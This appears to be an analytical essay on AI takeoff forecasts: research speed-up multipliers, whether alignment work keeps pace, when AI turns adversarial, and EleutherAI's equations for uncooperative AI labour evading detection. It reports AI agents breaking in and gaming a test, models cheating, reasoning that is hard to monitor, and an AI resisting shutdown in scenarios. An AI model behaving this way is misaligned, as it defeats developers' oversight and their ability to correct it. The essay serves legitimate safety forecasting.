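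The choice of closing marker, the event after which AI is too dangerous to rely on, matters more when progress is slow. Suppose one forecaster's marker takes two more years of human research to reach than another's. The markers would be 2.4 months apart if research went at ten times the human pace, but about nine months apart at 2.6 times. OpenAI named superintelligence as the danger, *AI 2027* has an AI turn against its developer three months before superintelligence, and Carlsmith's marker moves as people improve their precautions. The break-ins of July 2026 are evidence about whether AI can escape, but not about how soon it would want to or how soon it could overpower everyone.

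### How strongly AI speeds up AI research

Forecasts differ on how much AI will speed up research, which is mostly a disagreement about facts. Suppose that people alone would need four years to get from AI that can help with alignment research to AI that is too dangerous to rely on. That would take 16 months if AI makes research three times as fast on average, 4.8 months at ten times, and 1.6 months at thirty times. *AI 2027* allows for errors of about this size. It says the progress it describes over 2027 could plausibly go up to about five times slower or faster, so what takes a year in the story could take anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

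Part of the apparent disagreement between Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate and Greenblatt's comes from measuring different things and assuming different coding speeds. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that a superhuman coder would make progress in algorithms 5 times as fast. If algorithms provide half of AI progress and chips the other half, total progress would be only 3 times as fast (0.5 × 5 + 0.5). Greenblatt estimates that total progress would be 1.7 times as fast, but for a company whose engineers work 10 times as fast, whereas Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that coding becomes 100 times as fast.

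Forecasters still disagree about how fast research will go once AI does nearly all of it. In Kwa's model, research is only 2.6 times as fast at 99% automation, while Kokotajlo and Lifland expect a superhuman AI researcher to make it 25 times as fast. Work that would take humans four years without AI would take about 18 months at the first speed and less than two months at the second.

The evidence covers only the bottom of this range. METR found that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled in speed, which makes it hard to believe that there is no speed-up, but doesn't show whether to expect a 3-fold or a 30-fold one. Whitfill and Wu's data on chips and researchers support either side, depending on how large an experiment has to be. A weaker speed-up also delays the opening, which is a large part of why the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model gave later dates than the model behind *AI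 2027*.

### How far alignment research shares the speed-up

Even forecasters who agree on the calendar can disagree about how much alignment work gets done in it. In this table, capabilities research advances by four human-only years in every row, and alignment research gets either the full multiplier or a third of it:

| Capabilities multiplier | Calendar time | Alignment work, full multiplier | Alignment multiplier at a third | Alignment work at a third |
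|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 months | 48 months | 1 | 16 months |
| 10 | 4.8 months | 48 months | 3.3 | 16 months |
| 30 | 1.6 months | 48 months | 10 | 16 months |

The amount of alignment work depends on the ratio between the two multipliers and on how much progress separates the markers, not on how fast AI progress goes. At a ratio of one third, alignment research falls 32 months behind in every row, including the top row, where AI doesn't help it at all. Faster progress does leave people less time to read the results. In *AI 2027*, people need several days to double-check what the superhuman coder does in one.

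Forecasters rarely state this ratio. Cotra thinks much safety research resembles other machine-learning research, which implies a ratio close to one for experiments. Greenblatt expects a lower ratio because AI does sloppy work where people can't easily check it. Carlsmith wrote in a reply to a reader that capabilities research may very well be inherently easier to automate. In the 2026 studies, agents did well on alignment problems with a score to improve and badly on research questions without one, which is consistent with a ratio that varies with the type of work.

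Greenblatt and Stastny propose improving the AI skills that alignment needs, such as conceptual reasoning, so that AI can automate safety research sooner relative to when it reaches more dangerous abilities. A LessWrong writer objects in *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* that poor judgement and unreliability on questions without a known answer hold back both safety and capabilities research, so fixing them would speed up both. The writer gives the example of the instruction "let's think step by step", which seemed a harmless way to get better answers but led to the far more capable reasoning models.

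The same writer accepts that some narrow philosophical skills might help alignment research more than capabilities research. But people could hand the research to an AI with those skills only if it were also trustworthy, and the writer expects that requirement to be harder to meet. If so, an estimate of the ratio based only on ability is too high.

### When misalignment becomes adversarial

If the multiplier is rising steeply when an AI turns against its developer, a month's difference in that date changes the total enormously. *AI 2027* gives a multiplier of 4 in March 2027, 10 in June, 25 in August and 50 in September. Holding each value until the next one gives

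3 × 4 + 2 × 10 + 1 × 25 = 57 months

of alignment work before September, if alignment research shares the whole speed-up. If the AI turned a month earlier, the total would be 32 months, and if it turned a month later, 107. With only a third of the speed-up, the three totals would be about 11, 19 and 36 months.

In *AI 2027*, misalignment becomes adversarial at about the time AI surpasses the best human researchers. The previous model tends to do what looks good and is honest only about things that training can verify, but it isn't plotting. Greenblatt thinks sloppiness is the more likely problem around full automation and worries more about scheming in AI far more capable than that. Narayanan and Kapoor expect bad behaviour to show up while AI has only minor responsibilities.

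The date in *AI 2027* depends partly on a guess that companies would let models pass long lists of numbers back to themselves instead of reasoning in text. These lists could carry more than 1,000 times as much information as text but would be very hard for people to read. *AI 2027* says that misalignment would be much easier to notice, and its story more optimistic, if the first AIs to automate AI research still reasoned mostly in honest English. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 still tended to reveal its plans to cheat, but OpenAI found that its own models' reasoning was getting harder to monitor. The AI agents' attack on Hugging Face doesn't settle the date either, since the agents seemed to be mainly trying to find out how their test was scored.

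### EleutherAI's model of the race

In 2026 the research group EleutherAI published a model by David Johnston that combines AI's growing role in research and people's ability to oversee it in one set of equations. The model divides the AI labour that builds future AI into cooperative and uncooperative work. Work is uncooperative if a sufficiently thorough later audit would flag it as misbehaviour and it tends to produce more such misbehaviour in later systems.

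Let u be the uncooperative share of AI labour, h the amount of human labour relative to AI labour, and x the fraction of misbehaviour that developers have found and fixed. The new uncooperative work is

U = (1 − x) × [k(1 − u) + kh + pu]

where k is "leakage", the share of well-intentioned work that accidentally produces uncooperative AI, and p is how well uncooperative AI reproduces itself compared with cooperative AI. The model allows different leakage for people and AI, but the central estimate uses the same value for both. The share then changes by

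u′ = γ(U/F − u)

where F is all new work and γ sets how quickly new models replace old ones. The share rises whenever new work is less cooperative than existing work.

Further equations determine x. In them, people and cooperative AIs build up ways to detect and fix misbehaviour, while uncooperative AIs build up ways to evade detection. Every expansion of AI also creates new blind spots, even if no AI is trying to hide.

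EleutherAI's central estimate starts with an uncooperative share of 5%, human labour equal to five times AI labour, and a detection rate of 50%. Developers have fixed a little over half of what they detect, so x is about 0.28. Leakage is 0.062 and p is 1. About 5% of new work is then uncooperative, so the share is stable. Once human labour becomes negligible, the same formula gives about 8%, because uncooperative AI's ability to reproduce itself has a larger effect. The share therefore rises, and the additional uncooperative labour increases evasion. The share stops rising at about 25%, when the detection rate has fallen to roughly a third.

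Johnston treats anything above 10% as high risk. In simulations that vary the inputs, 35% of cases stay below that line. Starting from the central case, any one of these changes would also keep the share below it:

- leakage of about half the estimate
- three times as much work on monitoring
- a sixfold increase in how quickly developers fix known problems

The model can also be used to estimate how long the window lasts, though Johnston doesn't use it that way. Suppose the window opens when AI labour equals human labour, which doubles the speed of research, and closes when the uncooperative share reaches 10%. On the central path, the window lasts about 1.4 years if AI labour doubles every five months. If the window closes when the uncooperative share reaches 20% instead, it lasts more than five years.

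The speed of takeoff doesn't affect the path, because u′ is the change in u per unit of growth in AI labour, not per month. Anything that makes all AI labour grow faster speeds up cooperative work, uncooperative work and monitoring alike, so it cancels out of the equations. In the table above, alignment work likewise depended on the ratio and not on the speed. The result would not hold if some part of oversight, such as reading results or passing laws, ran at a human pace.

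The model therefore doesn't settle whether alignment research keeps up. The central estimate assumes that AI is as good at monitoring, relative to people, as it is at building AI, and that the long-run detection rate is 50% as long as uncooperative AI remains rare. Johnston has no direct evidence for the 50% figure.

The model has other limits that are just as serious. It treats all misbehaviour seen today as self-propagating, although almost none of it is. If only a tenth were, the uncooperative share would end up at about 1.5%. The model also holds leakage constant, and it becomes unreliable once uncooperative AI is common enough to fight back openly. Johnston calls the predictions "not at all robust" in a companion post, *Can we build an early warning system for loss of control*, and says that making uncooperative AI 3% to 4% better at reproducing itself changes the outcome of the central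 case to complete takeover. The model is more useful for showing which quantities matter than for predicting an outcome.

The simulation also suggests how much warning people might get. If observed misbehaviour is no higher than today's when AI labour equals human labour, 60% of cases end well, compared with 29% if it is higher. But for every case that ends well, another with almost the same observed record ends badly. A sudden change like the one in *AI 2027* would be easier to see, because a new uncooperative AI needs time to develop ways of hiding.

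### Whether anyone spends a lead on slowing down

A company or government can lengthen the window by slowing down, and each extra month adds more alignment research when AI speeds up the work more. If AI speeds up alignment research a third as much as capabilities research, a one-month pause adds one month of alignment work at the pre-AI pace when capabilities research is 3 times faster, about three months when it is 10 times faster, and ten months when it is 30 times faster. The forecasts also assume very different leads over rivals. The company in *AI 2027* is two months ahead of its Chinese rival, Cotra expects the leading companies to be about a month apart, and Karnofsky's imaginary company has a lead of up to two years.

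In *AI 2027*, the leading company's safety team finds signs that its newest AI is misaligned, and wants to stop using that AI and go back to its predecessor. The company's leaders hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and they could lose their lead if they pause. In the ending where they slow down, the research multiplier falls from 70 to 20, according to EleutherAI. At a multiplier of 20, a two-month lead would allow 40 months' worth of alignment work if that work gets the full speed-up, or about 13 months' worth if it gets a third of it.

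Johnston also estimated what it would take to keep the AI in that story under control. He set leakage at 0.9 to represent an AI that turns out uncooperative almost regardless of what its developers intend. Holding the uncooperative share to just over 10% then requires monitoring and fixing to become about 30 times as productive relative to AI progress. He estimates that in the slowdown ending, AI progress falls to a tenth of its former speed and safety effort grows tenfold. If ten times the effort produces about three times the results, the combined improvement is also about thirtyfold. This match only weakly supports the ending, because he inferred the inputs from the story's prose and a leakage of 0.8 or 0.99 would have given a very different answer.

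A lead may be worth much less if the company waits until its AI is already working against it. In the slowdown ending, the company shuts down its misaligned AI without resistance. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* describes a different outcome, because the group thinks it plausible that such an AI would resist.

Most of the forecasts leave out the political question of whether anyone will slow down. The AI Futures Project's 2026 dates assume that AI advances as fast as is feasible, while its *AI 2040* scenario adds a decade of delay. The two don't contradict each other, because they assume different conditions. The evidence so far is that companies have paused for weeks, and that Anthropic would slow down for longer only if others did too. Someone who assumes a one-year window by default and gives a ten-year delay a 10% chance would get an average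 window of two years (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11), even though there would be a 90% chance of the window lasting only one year.
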